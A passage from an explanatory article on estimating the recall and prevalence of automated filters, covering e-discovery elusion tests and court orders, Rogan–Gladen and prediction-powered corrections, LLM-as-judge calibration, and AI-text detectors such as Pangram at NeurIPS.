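A tester who samples only the unread documents takes all 250,000 documents marked relevant as correct and adds the 80,000 estimated misses:

250,000 / (250,000 + 80,000) = 76%.

A tester who samples all three groups gets

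225,000 / (225,000 + 300,000 + 80,000) = 37%.

Almost all of the difference comes from the 300,000 relevant documents that reviewers rejected. Removing only the 25,000 documents wrongly marked relevant would lower the estimate to 74%. Sampling error can't explain the gap, because the 95% confidence interval around the first estimate is about 71% to 82%, well above 37%. That interval accounts for chance in which documents were sampled, but not for a group of documents that nobody sampled.

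The figures are hypothetical, and only very poor reviewers would wrongly reject that many documents. Douglas Forrest, who wrote the article, works for a discovery firm and has advised plaintiffs' lawyers in two of the cases he cites in favour of wider sampling. The arithmetic is still correct, but it doesn't show how often real reviews lose documents this way.

When an AI filter acts alone, no human reviewers reject items, so all its misses are among the items it passed and can be estimated from a sample of those. But when a filter has several stages, as on the large platforms described earlier, the tester needs a sample from each point where an item can leave the chain. ACEDS gives the example of lawyers who use search terms to select documents for review. If the terms capture 50% of the relevant documents and the review finds 70% of those, overall recall is 35%, but a test that starts after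 the search will give 70%.

### Evidence from an Irish lawsuit

O'Halloran and colleagues compared the two kinds of estimate in a real case, a claim for about a billion dollars over the accounts of a failed Irish insurance company. They used 169,000 of the case's more than 300 million documents. Ten barristers, paid at commercial rates, searched for documents on ten broad topics, once with each of two active learning tools. One tool was a leading commercial product, which ACEDS identifies as Relativity's. The other came from Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack, who co-wrote the study.

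For the commercial tool, the barristers first did an elusion test on a sample of the documents they had not read, and other reviewers then judged the same sample. The researchers also ran a stratified test, dividing the documents into eleven groups by which tool had found them and how the barristers had marked them. They planned to sample 5,600 documents, which an independent reviewer judged without seeing the earlier decisions. The lawsuit settled before the work was complete, so only six topics have results from every test.

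| Topic | Recall from elusion test, original reviewers | Recall from elusion test, other reviewers | Recall from stratified test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical reserves | 94% | 94% | 65% |
| 3. Claims handling | 89% | 98% | 69% |
| 4. Underwriting and pricing | 40% | 54% | 54% |
| 5. Audit work | 40% | 32% | 24% |
| 7. Dealings with a related company | 67% | 93% | 42% |
| 9. Loans and guarantees | 91% | 40% | 55% |

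On five of the six topics, the original reviewers' elusion test gave a recall 16 to 36 percentage points higher than the stratified test did. On underwriting, it gave a recall 14 points lower. The gap sizes are somewhat uncertain. Harbison, Grossman and colleagues describe the same tests in *Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project*, but give stratified results of 73% for the first topic and 88% for claims handling. With those figures, the gap shrinks from 29 points to 21 on the first topic and from 20 points to 1 on claims handling. The other four gaps barely change.

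Both papers offer explanations beyond the missing groups. The barristers knew their sample came from documents that weren't supposed to be relevant, and every relevant one they found would lower the score of their own work. Harbison and colleagues think reviewers in this position, consciously or not, apply a stricter standard of relevance than they did during the review. A vague topic makes this easy. On one such topic, a market analysis category without a stratified test, the two elusion tests gave recall of 98% and 100%. Harbison and colleagues attribute these results to the vague definition, which let reviewers justify marking almost every document in the sample as not relevant.

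Using different reviewers didn't reliably fix the problem. Estimated recall fell from 91% to 40% on the topic of loans and guarantees, but rose from 67% to 93% on dealings with a related company. A few documents can cause swings this large. On loans and guarantees, the reviewers had found roughly 1,100 relevant documents and left about 164,000 unread. If the sample had the typical size of 2,395, it would contain about 2 relevant documents at 91% recall and about 24 at 40%. The two sets of reviewers could therefore have agreed on 99% of the sample and still produced these estimates.

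The same sensitivity can make a good filter look bad. If the person checking the discard pile in the 100,000-item example wrongly labels 1% of the harmless items as targets, the estimated number of misses rises from 100 to about 1,080, and estimated recall falls from 90% to 45%. It therefore makes sense for a second person to check every apparent miss before anyone uses the count to estimate misses in the whole pile. The second person should also check some of the items labelled harmless, to catch targets the first person overlooked.

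Harbison and colleagues show that competent reviewers can disagree widely. When pairs of barristers marked the same documents, they agreed on 56% to 97% of them, depending on the topic. Experienced lawyers who then checked some of the work disagreed with the barristers about as often as the barristers disagreed with each other. At the same batch number in one four-person review, one barrister was still marking 100% of documents relevant while the other three were marking 3%, 25% and 59%. Decisions like these determine both the number of correct flags and the number of misses in the recall formula.

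In *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery*, Cormack, Grossman and colleagues (2024) argue that a recall estimate is valid only if the people who judge the sample are independent of the process under test. They distrust recall as an absolute score and find it most useful for comparing methods. They propose building blind judgements into the review itself. An organisation with an AI filter can do something similar by mixing discarded and flagged items in one queue, so that the people labelling them can't tell which ones the filter discarded.

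O'Halloran and colleagues go further and want lawyers to give up the elusion test altogether. Their data are good evidence against relying on it alone, but a stratified test also needs a sample of the unread documents. Two of the researchers developed the competing tool, and the comparison was meant to convince a court that this tool was no worse than the commercial one. The stratified test also used a single independent reviewer as its standard, and the printed formula doesn't show how the researchers weighted the eleven groups by size, which can greatly affect the result. The general direction of the error is more believable than the size of any individual gap.

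### The Redgrave study

In June 2026, the law firm Redgrave published a comparison that more clearly separates the two places where documents get lost. Keeling, who co-wrote it, summarises the results in *Results Are In*, on the website of Relativity, which sells both tools tested. The researchers used about 45,000 documents from a public archive on the opioid maker Mallinckrodt. A document counted as relevant only if it contained evidence that someone had complied with certain federal rules, violated them or recklessly disregarded them, so mentioning opioid sales wasn't enough.

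A team of 24 people reviewed the documents with active learning software. Separately, a generative AI tool called aiR for Review classified the same documents under a lawyer's supervision. An expert then labelled a random sample of all the documents without seeing either result. Cameron reports in *Gen AI TAR* that the sample had 1,000 documents and that the expert marked 73 of them as relevant.

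| | Generative AI | People with active learning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 88% | 64% |
| Precision | 29% | 39% |
| Elusion rate | 1% | 3% |
| Hours of human work | about 18 | about 1,123 |

The active learning software had reported a recall of 100% for the human team's review. It based that figure on a sample of the documents it had never shown to the reviewers, none of which was relevant. The expert's sample also included documents that the reviewers had read and rejected. In a passage that ACEDS quotes, the study attributes the missing documents to these rejections. The software also trained on the wrong decisions, which may have led it to rank similar documents lower.

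The review therefore had two elusion rates, zero among the unread documents and 3% among all the documents that the team and the software had treated as not relevant. Both can be correct because they describe different sets of documents, so readers need to know which set a rate covers.

The recall figures are imprecise because the sample contained only 73 relevant documents. The 64% corresponds to about 47 of the 73, with a 95% interval from 53% to 74%. The AI tool's interval is 78% to 93%. This uncertainty is too small to explain the difference between the two methods or the gap between 64% and 100%.

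The expert's labels were imperfect too. He later rechecked 151 documents that he had marked not relevant but the AI had flagged, with the AI's explanation in front of him. He changed ten to relevant, and Cameron reports that the expert moved another six to "borderline". Cameron calculates that the expert had originally missed at least 10 of 83 relevant documents, or 12%. Cameron also points out that nobody asked the expert to reconsider any document he had marked relevant, and that nobody above him judged whether the explanations were right or only persuasive. Adding the ten documents would raise the AI tool's recall slightly, to 89%, but a check restricted to documents the AI had flagged could hardly have lowered it.

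Several parties to the study had something to gain from it. Relativity promotes it as independent evidence in *Putting Gen AI to the Test*, its marketing page for the report. Cimplifi, which also sells AI-supported reviews, ran the human review and describes it in *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026). It says its reviewers didn't know they were part of a study, which reduces the risk that they held back. As the study acknowledges, one team's 64% isn't a general figure for human review. But the result shows that a correctly drawn sample can be 100% clean even when the review it came from has missed about a third of what it was meant to find.

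### What American courts have required

Several courts have ordered the wider kind of sampling. The template is a 2018 order in the Broiler Chicken antitrust litigation. Grossman wrote it as special master, an expert the judge appoints to handle part of a case. According to ACEDS, the order required samples of 500 documents marked relevant, 500 marked not relevant and 2,000 unread, the same design as the five-million-document example.

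According to ACEDS, the court handling passengers' sexual assault claims against Uber rejected the company's plan in 2024 to sample only the unread documents and required the same three samples. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, reports that the court also made Uber disclose recall and prevalence but declined to set a required percentage for either. Three of the article's five authors work for Relativity.

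The Insulin Pricing order of April 2025 gives the reasons on both sides most clearly. The defendant wanted to rely on an elusion sample. The judge agreed that the party with the documents normally knows best how to search them, and she was reluctant to let the other side dictate the test. But the defendant still had to show that its own test was reasonable, and on the limited evidence she feared "opaque and potentially unreliable recall calculations". She ordered the Broiler Chicken method, including samples from the full set of documents.

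Other judges have accepted narrower tests or left the choice open. Ahmadia and colleagues cite City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt, a 2018 case in which the court described the elusion test as useful for checking whether a production was adequate. They also cite a 2024 order in litigation over social media and adolescents that required "reasonable steps" to validate a review without specifying any. In their view, litigants can't use federal court rulings to judge their own searches because the courts have said too little about what counts as a successful one.

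None of these disputes involved a generative AI tool making the final decision. At a mock hearing in 2026, a retired judge accepted such a tool based on its recall and precision. Cameron (2026) criticised the result in *Legalweek's GenAI mock courtroom may be the warning nobody heeded* and reported Grossman's complaint that the profession had begun deploying such tools without independent validation.

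A real ruling followed that summer, in *Schulte v. LinkedIn*. Subscribers to LinkedIn Premium accuse the company of monopolising a market. LinkedIn told them that it would narrow its files with 25 search strings and then use aiR for Review to classify the remaining documents by relevance. People would check samples from each category. The subscribers asked for elusion estimates, the document error rate and the number of people checking the tool's decisions. They also wanted LinkedIn to run the tool on all the agreed files, because search terms could remove relevant documents before they reached the tool.

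The judge refused both requests. *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (Toal, Chepiga and Gotler, 2026) describes her two reasons for not compelling the error figures. An earlier order in the case required LinkedIn only to disclose that it was using technology-assisted review, and it had done so. Courts also disfavour "discovery on discovery", meaning demands for information about how the other side searched, unless there is evidence of a specific deficiency, and the subscribers had pointed only to the number of documents involved, 204,444. She refused the request about search terms because the subscribers had never argued that the terms were too narrow, and because running the tool on several terabytes of files would have been expensive. She told the parties to negotiate the terms.

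There is a good case for this approach. Information about a search rarely bears on who should win the lawsuit, and if suspicion were enough to obtain it, the parties could have costly arguments about every search. Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026) calls the ruling correct because AI is only another way of making predictions within an established process. Arnold & Porter and Toal's firm, Paul, Weiss, both represent companies in litigation, so they have an interest in rules that let companies choose their own methods.

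The subscribers needed evidence that documents were missing to obtain the figures that would best show whether any were. The established process is also less reassuring after the Irish and Redgrave results, which showed people and software missing many documents that the usual check did not reveal. Still, the ruling doesn't contradict Insulin Pricing, where both sides agreed that the defendant had to validate its review and argued about which documents to sample. In Schulte, the parties disputed what LinkedIn had to disclose. LinkedIn's own checks may well have produced an elusion estimate, but the subscribers weren't entitled to see it.

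Outsiders in this position have to look for individual misses. ACEDS suggests searching the documents they received for gaps in the dates, for mentions of attachments and reports that nobody produced, and for emails that turn up only in another company's files. Recall can't be calculated from these finds, because nobody knows how many other misses left no trace, but they can supply the specific deficiency a court wants to see. In *Deal Genius v. O2COOL*, a 2023 case that Ahmadia and colleagues cite, running an additional search term on the unread documents was enough to cast doubt on the elusion test.

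## Correcting counts that come from the filter itself

Sampling the discard pile takes days of human labelling, while the filter's own counts are free. An organisation may therefore put the share of flagged items on a dashboard and treat it as the prevalence. But the flagged share includes false positives and leaves out misses:

flagged share = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate.

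In the earlier example, the filter flags 1,890 of 100,000 items, or 1.89%, although only 1% are targets. When targets become ten times rarer, the flagged share falls only to 1.09%, because the number of false positives hardly changes. Anyone relying on the flagged share would think that targets had fallen by about two fifths, when they had fallen by nine tenths. If targets made up more than about 9% of the stream, this filter's misses would outnumber its false positives, and the flagged share would be lower than the true share of targets.

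### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If the filter's error rates are known, the equation can be solved for prevalence. Writing the false positive rate as 1 − specificity gives

flagged share = prevalence × (recall + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

and therefore

prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for medical screening in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). The share of positive tests is a similarly bad estimate of the share of people who have the disease.

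Suppose a filter with 80% recall and 99% specificity flags 3% of a stream. The corrected prevalence is 0.02 / 0.79, or 2.5%. The table shows the corrected prevalence at other error rates.

| Recall | Specificity | Corrected prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 99% | 2.5% |
| 70% | 99% | 2.9% |
| 80% | 97.5% | 0.65% |
| 80% | 97% | 0% |
| 80% | 96.5% | −0.65% |

Lowering recall by ten points changes the estimate only slightly, but lowering specificity by 1.5 points cuts it to about a quarter of its value, because almost everything in the stream is a non-target. Ausvet's *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, an online calculator for epidemiologists, warns that a result below zero is inconsistent with the assumed error rates. A tester who gets −0.65% therefore knows something is wrong, but nothing about an incorrect estimate of 0.65% would reveal the error.

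*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest deals with this. Every day, an AI model labels a random sample of the content users viewed. This labeller is separate from the filters that enforce the rules. If 0.1% of views are of violating content and the labeller wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of its positive labels are wrong. Pinterest therefore tunes the labeller's prompts mainly to avoid false positives. It normally reports the uncorrected figure, and corrects it once the false positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured prevalence or the labeller's bias approaches the smallest change the team wants to detect.

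Meta's *Prevalence* describes a method that doesn't need the correction because people label the sampled views. People make mistakes too, so Meta sometimes has two people label a view and a third settle disagreements. Meta finds too few examples of very rare violations to make a precise estimate, so it gives only an upper limit. Both companies count views instead of posts, so a rule-breaking post that a million people see counts a million times.

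### How precise the corrected figure is

The tester has to estimate recall and specificity from a calibration sample, a set of items that have both a filter decision and a human label. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, first posted in November 2025, show how errors in these estimates widen the confidence interval. They wrote for researchers who use one language model to grade another's answers, but the same arithmetic applies to a filter. The variance of the corrected prevalence is approximately

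[F(1 − F)/n + (1 − P)² × S(1 − S)/m₀ + P² × R(1 − R)/m₁] / (R + S − 1)².

Here F is the share of the n items that the filter flagged, and P is the corrected prevalence. S is the specificity, measured on m₀ non-targets, and R is the recall, measured on m₁ targets.

Suppose the 3% comes from 100,000 items, and the tester measured specificity on 1,000 non-targets and recall on 100 targets. If the tester treats the two rates as exact, the 95% interval for prevalence is 2.4% to 2.7%. Lee and colleagues' method, which also adjusts for small samples, gives about 1.6% to 3.3%. Running the filter on more items would hardly narrow this interval, because nearly nine tenths of the variance comes from the specificity estimate, which is based on only ten false positives.

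More human labels would help, especially labels of non-targets. Lee and colleagues suggest using a small pilot sample to decide how to divide the remaining labels between targets and non-targets. In this example, their rule gives about seven non-targets for each target. The sample must also include items the filter discarded, because flagged items alone can only be used to estimate precision.

The corrected figure also depends on who supplies the human labels. *AraCrypto-ML* (2026) applied the correction to a model's labels for Arabic Facebook posts about cryptocurrency. The estimated share of promotional posts fell from 23.9% to 15.0%. The estimated share of educational posts was 23.3% before correction. After correction, it was 19.5% with the study's reference labels, 12.7% with one annotator's labels, and 24.0% with the other annotator's.

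A tester with a random calibration sample can often get a better estimate by ignoring the filter and counting the targets in the sample. Lee and colleagues tested seven AI judges on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two chatbot answers is better. None was accurate enough for its corrected estimate to beat one made directly from the same number of human labels. On an easier benchmark, even the small model GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

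### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) combines many machine labels with a few human ones without estimating recall or specificity. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) lists uses ranging from disease prevalence to ratings of toxic text.

Suppose the example filter flags 1.89% of a month's items. People label a random sample of 10,000 items from the whole month and find 104 targets, while the filter flags 195 of the same 10,000. On this sample, the filter's count is too high by 91 items, or 0.91 percentage points. Subtracting that from 1.89% gives an estimated prevalence of 0.98%.

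A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human count and uses the filter to adjust for the luck of the draw:

prevalence = target share in the sample + λ × (flagged share in the stream − flagged share in the sample).

The sample contains slightly more flagged items than the stream, 1.95% against 1.89%, so it probably also contains slightly too many targets. The best weight λ for this correction depends on how closely the filter's decisions follow the human labels. Here it is about 0.48, which gives an estimate of 1.04% − 0.48 × 0.06%, or 1.01%. Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the filter.

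Chen, Lu and colleagues compared these methods with the Rogan–Gladen correction in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (January 2026). They proved that with large random samples, PPI has lower variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect. They also proved that for yes-or-no labels, PPI++ with the best λ is as precise as any standard method can be. Applying their formulas to the example filter at 1% prevalence shows how many human labels each method would need for the same precision.

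| Method | Human labels needed |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 10,000 |
| Rogan–Gladen | about 13,600 |
| PPI | about 10,900 |
| PPI++ | about 5,800 |

The first two corrections are worse than ignoring the filter because its false positives add more noise than its correct flags remove. PPI++ gives the filter less weight, so it needs about 40% fewer labels.

The differences were larger in Chen and colleagues' own experiments, where the judges were much less accurate. They used Chatbot Arena votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models, with human labels for a random 10% of the comparisons. The 90% intervals for Claude's win rate were 27 to 30 percentage points wide with PPI++, 35 to 44 with PPI, and 76 to 96 with Rogan–Gladen, which is almost useless for a percentage. Their simulations covered prevalences from 10% to 90%, so they provide no direct evidence about very rare targets.

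PPI++ can also do worse than human labels alone when the sample is small, because the tester estimates λ from the same few labels. *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that PPI++ helps only when the correlation between machine and human labels is above a certain level. For normally distributed data with n human labels, that level is 1/√(n − 2), or about 0.10 with 100 labels. The example filter's correlation of about 0.65 is above that, but the threshold is only a rough guide for yes-or-no labels.

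Better statistics can't eliminate the need for human labels. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that when an AI judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. The savings in the paper's experiments were even smaller.

PPI's main advantage is that its estimate stays valid even if the filter is bad, provided the human sample is random. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested a related method with AI judges that all failed on the same items, about 8% of the total. The estimates stayed valid because people labelled items chosen at random, regardless of what the judges had decided.

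### Calibration borrowed from elsewhere

An organisation may reuse an old calibration sample to save labels. PPI then loses its guarantee, because the sample no longer comes from the stream being measured. Suppose the example filter was calibrated when prevalence was 1%, and prevalence has since fallen to 0.1%. Even with a very large old sample, PPI would estimate 0.2% and PPI++ 0.62%. Rogan–Gladen would still give the correct 0.1%, because it takes only recall and specificity from the old sample, and these haven't changed in this example. Lee and colleagues prefer the older Rogan–Gladen correction for this reason, despite its wider intervals.

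That advantage disappears if the error rates change too. If specificity falls from 99% to 98.9% while the tester keeps using the old figure, the Rogan–Gladen estimate doubles to 0.2%. Filters' error rates change over time, so an old calibration needs checking before anyone reuses it.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly a borrowed calibration can mislead. In May 2026, Fiedler compared how often two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered exam questions correctly, using two larger models as judges. In the table, "shared" means that one calibration served both small models, and "separate" means that each had its own. The figures are percentage points, with 95% intervals for the corrected estimates.

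| Gemma's lead over Qwen in biology | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Uncorrected | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++, separate | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

With a shared calibration, the correction made the error worse and put the wrong model ahead with high confidence. The judges were much better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones for Qwen than for Gemma. Fiedler measures this ability with Youden's J (recall + specificity − 1), which is the denominator of the Rogan–Gladen formula. A perfect judge has a J of 1, and random guessing gives 0. For Gemma's answers, J was 0.09 with one judge and 0.18 with the other, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen's. Dividing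 by a J close to zero greatly magnifies any error in the calibration.

Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and reporting the difference with a confidence interval. This check can catch a bad calibration but can't prove that a calibration is safe. For example, in mathematics, the intervals for the difference in J included zero and the two models were almost equally accurate, yet the shared correction put Gemma 5.7 to 8.9 points behind, with intervals that excluded zero. A platform could make the same mistake by calibrating its filter on English posts and then using that calibration to compare abuse in English and Portuguese.

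Fiedler's experiment covered different models, but applying one period's calibration to another requires a similar assumption. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) found in constructed examples that the choice of what to treat as stable mattered far more than sampling error. It suggests running two independent classifiers and checking whether their corrected estimates agree on the new data.

Researchers sometimes calibrate a filter on one kind of data and apply the correction to another because they lack the right labels. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of items from different peer reviews were similar. The researchers calibrated it on 164 pairs and applied the correction to 65,704. Some pairs in the larger set compared two human reviewers, but none of the calibration pairs did. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test their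 assumption that the error rates carry over.

### When the filter flags nothing

A correction also fails if the filter misses everything. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, found such a case when they tested a commercial AI agent that takes food and drink orders. The tests, for a Singapore coffee brand, used generated conversations in English and Mandarin, most with five to nine customer messages. A language model judged each conversation, and an automated gate decided whether it passed. A human analyst also read the full transcripts and the agent's calls to tools such as the shopping cart.

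In one batch of 100 conversations, the gate flagged none, but human review confirmed 23 distinct defects, such as agents losing track of the cart or mishandling a customer's order confirmation. When the flagged share is zero, the numerator of the Rogan–Gladen formula is specificity − 1, which can't be positive, so the corrected prevalence is zero or negative as long as the denominator, J, is positive. If the gate never flags any conversation, good or bad, specificity is 1 and J is zero, so the formula divides zero by zero.

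Zhang and colleagues conclude that a zero from such a gate is uninformative about the true rate without independent human data. A zero can be informative if someone has measured the gate's recall. If recall were 80% and the gate flagged none of 100 random conversations, we could be 95% confident that the defect rate was below about 4%. PPI would still work, because subtracting the gate's average error from zero gives the share of defects in the human sample.

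The judge had noticed many of the problems. In a larger set of 220 conversations, it noted suspected bugs in 125. By a keyword count, 114 of these notes described problems with the cart or with confirming orders. But the judge could score only whether the agent understood the customer's intent, matched the brand's voice and personalised its replies. It recorded 113 of the 114 under brand voice. The gate ignored these scores and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, didn't respond or broke a fixed rule. The result is therefore evidence about how the company connected the judge to the gate, and only weak evidence about what language models can detect.

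Zhang and colleagues give several other reasons for caution. The data come from one agent and one brand, and the generated conversations contain more of the difficult defects than ordinary traffic would. The count of 23 defects comes from a single analyst's review. When two people independently labelled a separate sample of 80 conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with 8 in common, so a single reader probably misses some. The 23 are distinct defects, not defective conversations, so the figure doesn't mean that 23% of the batch was faulty.

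The "one in five" in the title is a rough estimate. Across the pooled batches, the gate caught about 18% of the recurring problems that people found. Assuming similar recall, Zhang and colleagues calculate that if a gate reports defects in 10% of conversations, the true rate could be 29% to 56%. They present this only as an illustration, because they did not measure specificity and their recall figure is the share of problem types caught, whereas the formula requires the share of defective conversations caught.

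## Whether test results hold for the real stream

Most organisations first see a filter's error rates in somebody else's test, run on somebody else's material. Those rates can be correct there and wrong for the organisation's own stream, because a filter doesn't have a single false positive rate. It has one for each kind of item, and a test gives the average over the kinds it happened to include:

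overall false positive rate = sum, over all kinds, of (share of non-target items of that kind × false positive rate for that kind).

Recall is a similar average over the kinds of target item.

Suppose a filter wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless comments by native speakers and 5% of harmless comments by people still learning the language. If learners wrote 1% of the harmless comments in the test, the measured false positive rate is about 0.15%. On a platform where they write 30%, the same filter has a false positive rate of about 1.6%, about ten times as high.

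### One detector on many kinds of text

Detectors of AI-written text are a useful example because researchers have tested one, the commercial product Pangram, on very different material. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, found that it almost never made either kind of error "within our set of stimuli". That qualification matters, especially for misses, which were far more common in other tests. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), Pangram missed 26.5% of the social science abstracts that language models had rewritten and 45.2% of those in the health sciences. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), it recognised 71% of the machine-written texts in languages other than English, and an open detector recognised only 36%.

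Pangram's results are much steadier on text that people wrote without AI. It flagged 1 of 5,000 human abstracts in the study of rewritten abstracts, and 2 of 20,100 older web pages in the web study. The open detector flagged 1,593 of the same web pages, about 8%. Both sets are negative controls, meaning that the tester has good reason to believe they contain no targets and counts any flag as an error. Tests of AI-text detectors usually use text from before the release of ChatGPT as negative controls.

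The most relevant controls come from the stream's own past. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) used essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT, and Pangram labelled very few of them "AI". Its false positive rate was much higher when the researchers also counted the label "mixed" as AI use. A measured error rate therefore applies to the filter setting used as well as the material tested.

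Testing a detector on old texts can't fully explain why it flags some groups of recent texts more than others. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) ran Pangram on published abstracts from four fields. It flagged none of the 306 from 2013–2015. Among those from 2023–2025, it flagged 2.1% in chemistry and 26.6% in theology. Either theologians use AI more than chemists do, or Pangram wrongly flags recent theological prose. Texts with long words and academic vocabulary tended to score higher, which could point to wrongful flags, but Karr and colleagues measured this on originals and AI rewrites together.

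However, Pangram flagged none of the 74 older theology abstracts, so its false positive rate in that field was probably below about 4%. Unless theologians' own style has changed a great deal, most of the recent flags reflect some use of AI, though they don't show what the authors used it for.

### What the filter measures and what the rule forbids

A detector responds to wording, while many rules are about who did the thinking. Some conferences, for example, let reviewers polish a review with a language model but not have the model write it. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) tested whether detectors can tell polished reviews from model-written ones. They took peer reviews from 2017 or earlier, had models polish some, and had models write others with varying amounts of human input. The table shows their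 results for Pangram alongside those of Karr and colleagues for abstracts from 2013–2015.

| Text | Share flagged as AI |
|---|---|
| **Peer reviews (Saha and colleagues)** | |
| Written by people | 0% |
| Written by people, polished by a model | 3.1% |
| Expanded by a model from a person's main points | 92.6% |
| Written by a model from the paper and basic instructions | 97.0% |
| **Abstracts (Karr and colleagues)** | |
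| Written by people | 0% |
| Written by people, refined by a model | 64.4% |
| Written by a model from the article | 97.4% |

The two figures for polished text differ by a factor of twenty. This seems to be mostly because the researchers used "polishing" to mean different things. Saha and colleagues told the models to preserve the content, discarded reviews that grew by more than a quarter, and didn't count "mixed" labels as flags. Karr and colleagues asked for a rewrite that improved the prose and sounded more human, and they acknowledge that this went beyond correcting grammar. An organisation that used either figure would need to know which kind of polishing its own senders do.

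How often a detector flags polished reviews also depends on which model polished them. Pangram flagged 0.5% of the reviews polished by GPT-5 and 5.5% of those polished by Qwen-3-30B. Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem, at least for the detectors in *SnapJudge* (2026). On the same reviews, a threshold high enough to leave the polished ones unflagged also left most of the AI-written ones unflagged.

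Even a detector that identified AI wording without error could be wrong about what an organisation cares about. In a statistics blog post, *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?*, Jessica (2026) imagines a conference where 40% of authors do their own thinking and writing, 40% leave much of both to AI, and 20% have their own ideas but let AI do the writing. A near-perfect detector would flag nearly all the papers from the last two groups, but only two thirds of the flagged papers would come from authors who left much of the thinking to AI.

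Whether that is good enough depends on how bad each error is. If rejecting an acceptable paper is twice as bad as letting an unacceptable one through, rejecting on the flag alone makes sense only when more than two thirds of flagged papers are unacceptable. In Jessica's example, the share is exactly two thirds. If 25% of authors have their own ideas but let AI write, it falls to 62%, and the conference should not reject on the flag alone. She doesn't offer these percentages as estimates, and nobody seems to know the real ones.

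### The NeurIPS rule and the Pangram score

NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, has a track for position papers, which argue for a view. The track's 2026 rules avoided part of Jessica's problem by regulating how authors wrote their papers. Authors had to write the final paper substantially themselves, could use AI only for "copy-editing or similar peripheral changes", and had to declare how they had used it. NeurIPS (2026) explains that AI-written text can depart from what the authors meant, which leaves reviewers to check it.

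The organisers used Pangram to find papers that broke the rule. It scores a paper in three steps:

1. It divides the text into windows, by default of about 250 to 350 words.
2. It estimates the probability that each window contains AI-generated text, and flags the window if this exceeds 0.75.
3. It reports the share of windows that it flagged as the paper's score.

A score of 100% means that Pangram flagged every window, not that AI wrote every word. With default windows, 273 of the 969 submissions (28.2%) scored 100%.

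### What the control papers can establish

To check whether Pangram was misclassifying this kind of writing, the organisers ran it on 159 papers that FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, had accepted in 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Many position papers resemble FAccT papers in style and content. All 159 scored below 50%.

By the rule of three, the false positive rate could still be as high as about 1.9% after no flags in 159 papers. In a track of 969 papers, that would be at most 18 wrong flags, far fewer than 273. The controls are good evidence that most of the high scores did not come from misread human prose. The change between years also supports this. In the NeurIPS track for datasets and evaluations, the share of papers scoring at least 90% rose from 0.8% in 2025 to 9.3% in 2026, and human style is unlikely to have changed that much in a year.

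The controls provide much less evidence about any one author. Eighteen wrong flags would be a tenth of the 178 papers that NeurIPS later rejected. Jabarian and Imas propose that organisations cap the false positive rate, for example at 0.5%. Showing that a detector meets a 0.5% cap would take about 600 control papers with no flags.

The organisers also cited audits by Pangram and by outsiders that put the rate below 0.1%, or about one paper in this track. But the audits used other texts, and Pangram may have trained on some of its controls. Emi (2025), writing for Pangram in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, reports that no ICLR or NeurIPS paper from before 2022 produced a false positive, but acknowledges that some of those papers were in the training set. The FAccT papers had been public for years, so Pangram could have trained on them too.

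The control papers also differ from the submissions in ways that might matter. The FAccT papers had passed peer review, while NeurIPS screened everything that arrived, including papers no reviewer would have accepted. The controls were also written before AI text was widespread. Jessica mentions the worry that people who read a lot of AI text will start to write like it, and papers from 2022 can't show how Pangram classifies those people's writing.

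### The change of window size

Pangram's default window is long enough to contain one AI-written paragraph among several human ones, and Pangram might flag the whole window because of it. The organisers therefore tried smaller windows. To see how much this would reduce recall, they had ChatGPT generate ten "position papers" and scored them with each window size.

| Window size | Average score | Recall, score ≥ 50% | Recall, score ≥ 70% | Recall, score ≥ 90% | Recall, score = 100% |
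|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250–350 words (default) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| About 100 words | 91% | 100% | 100% | 70% | 0% |
| About 50 words | 61.8% | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0% |

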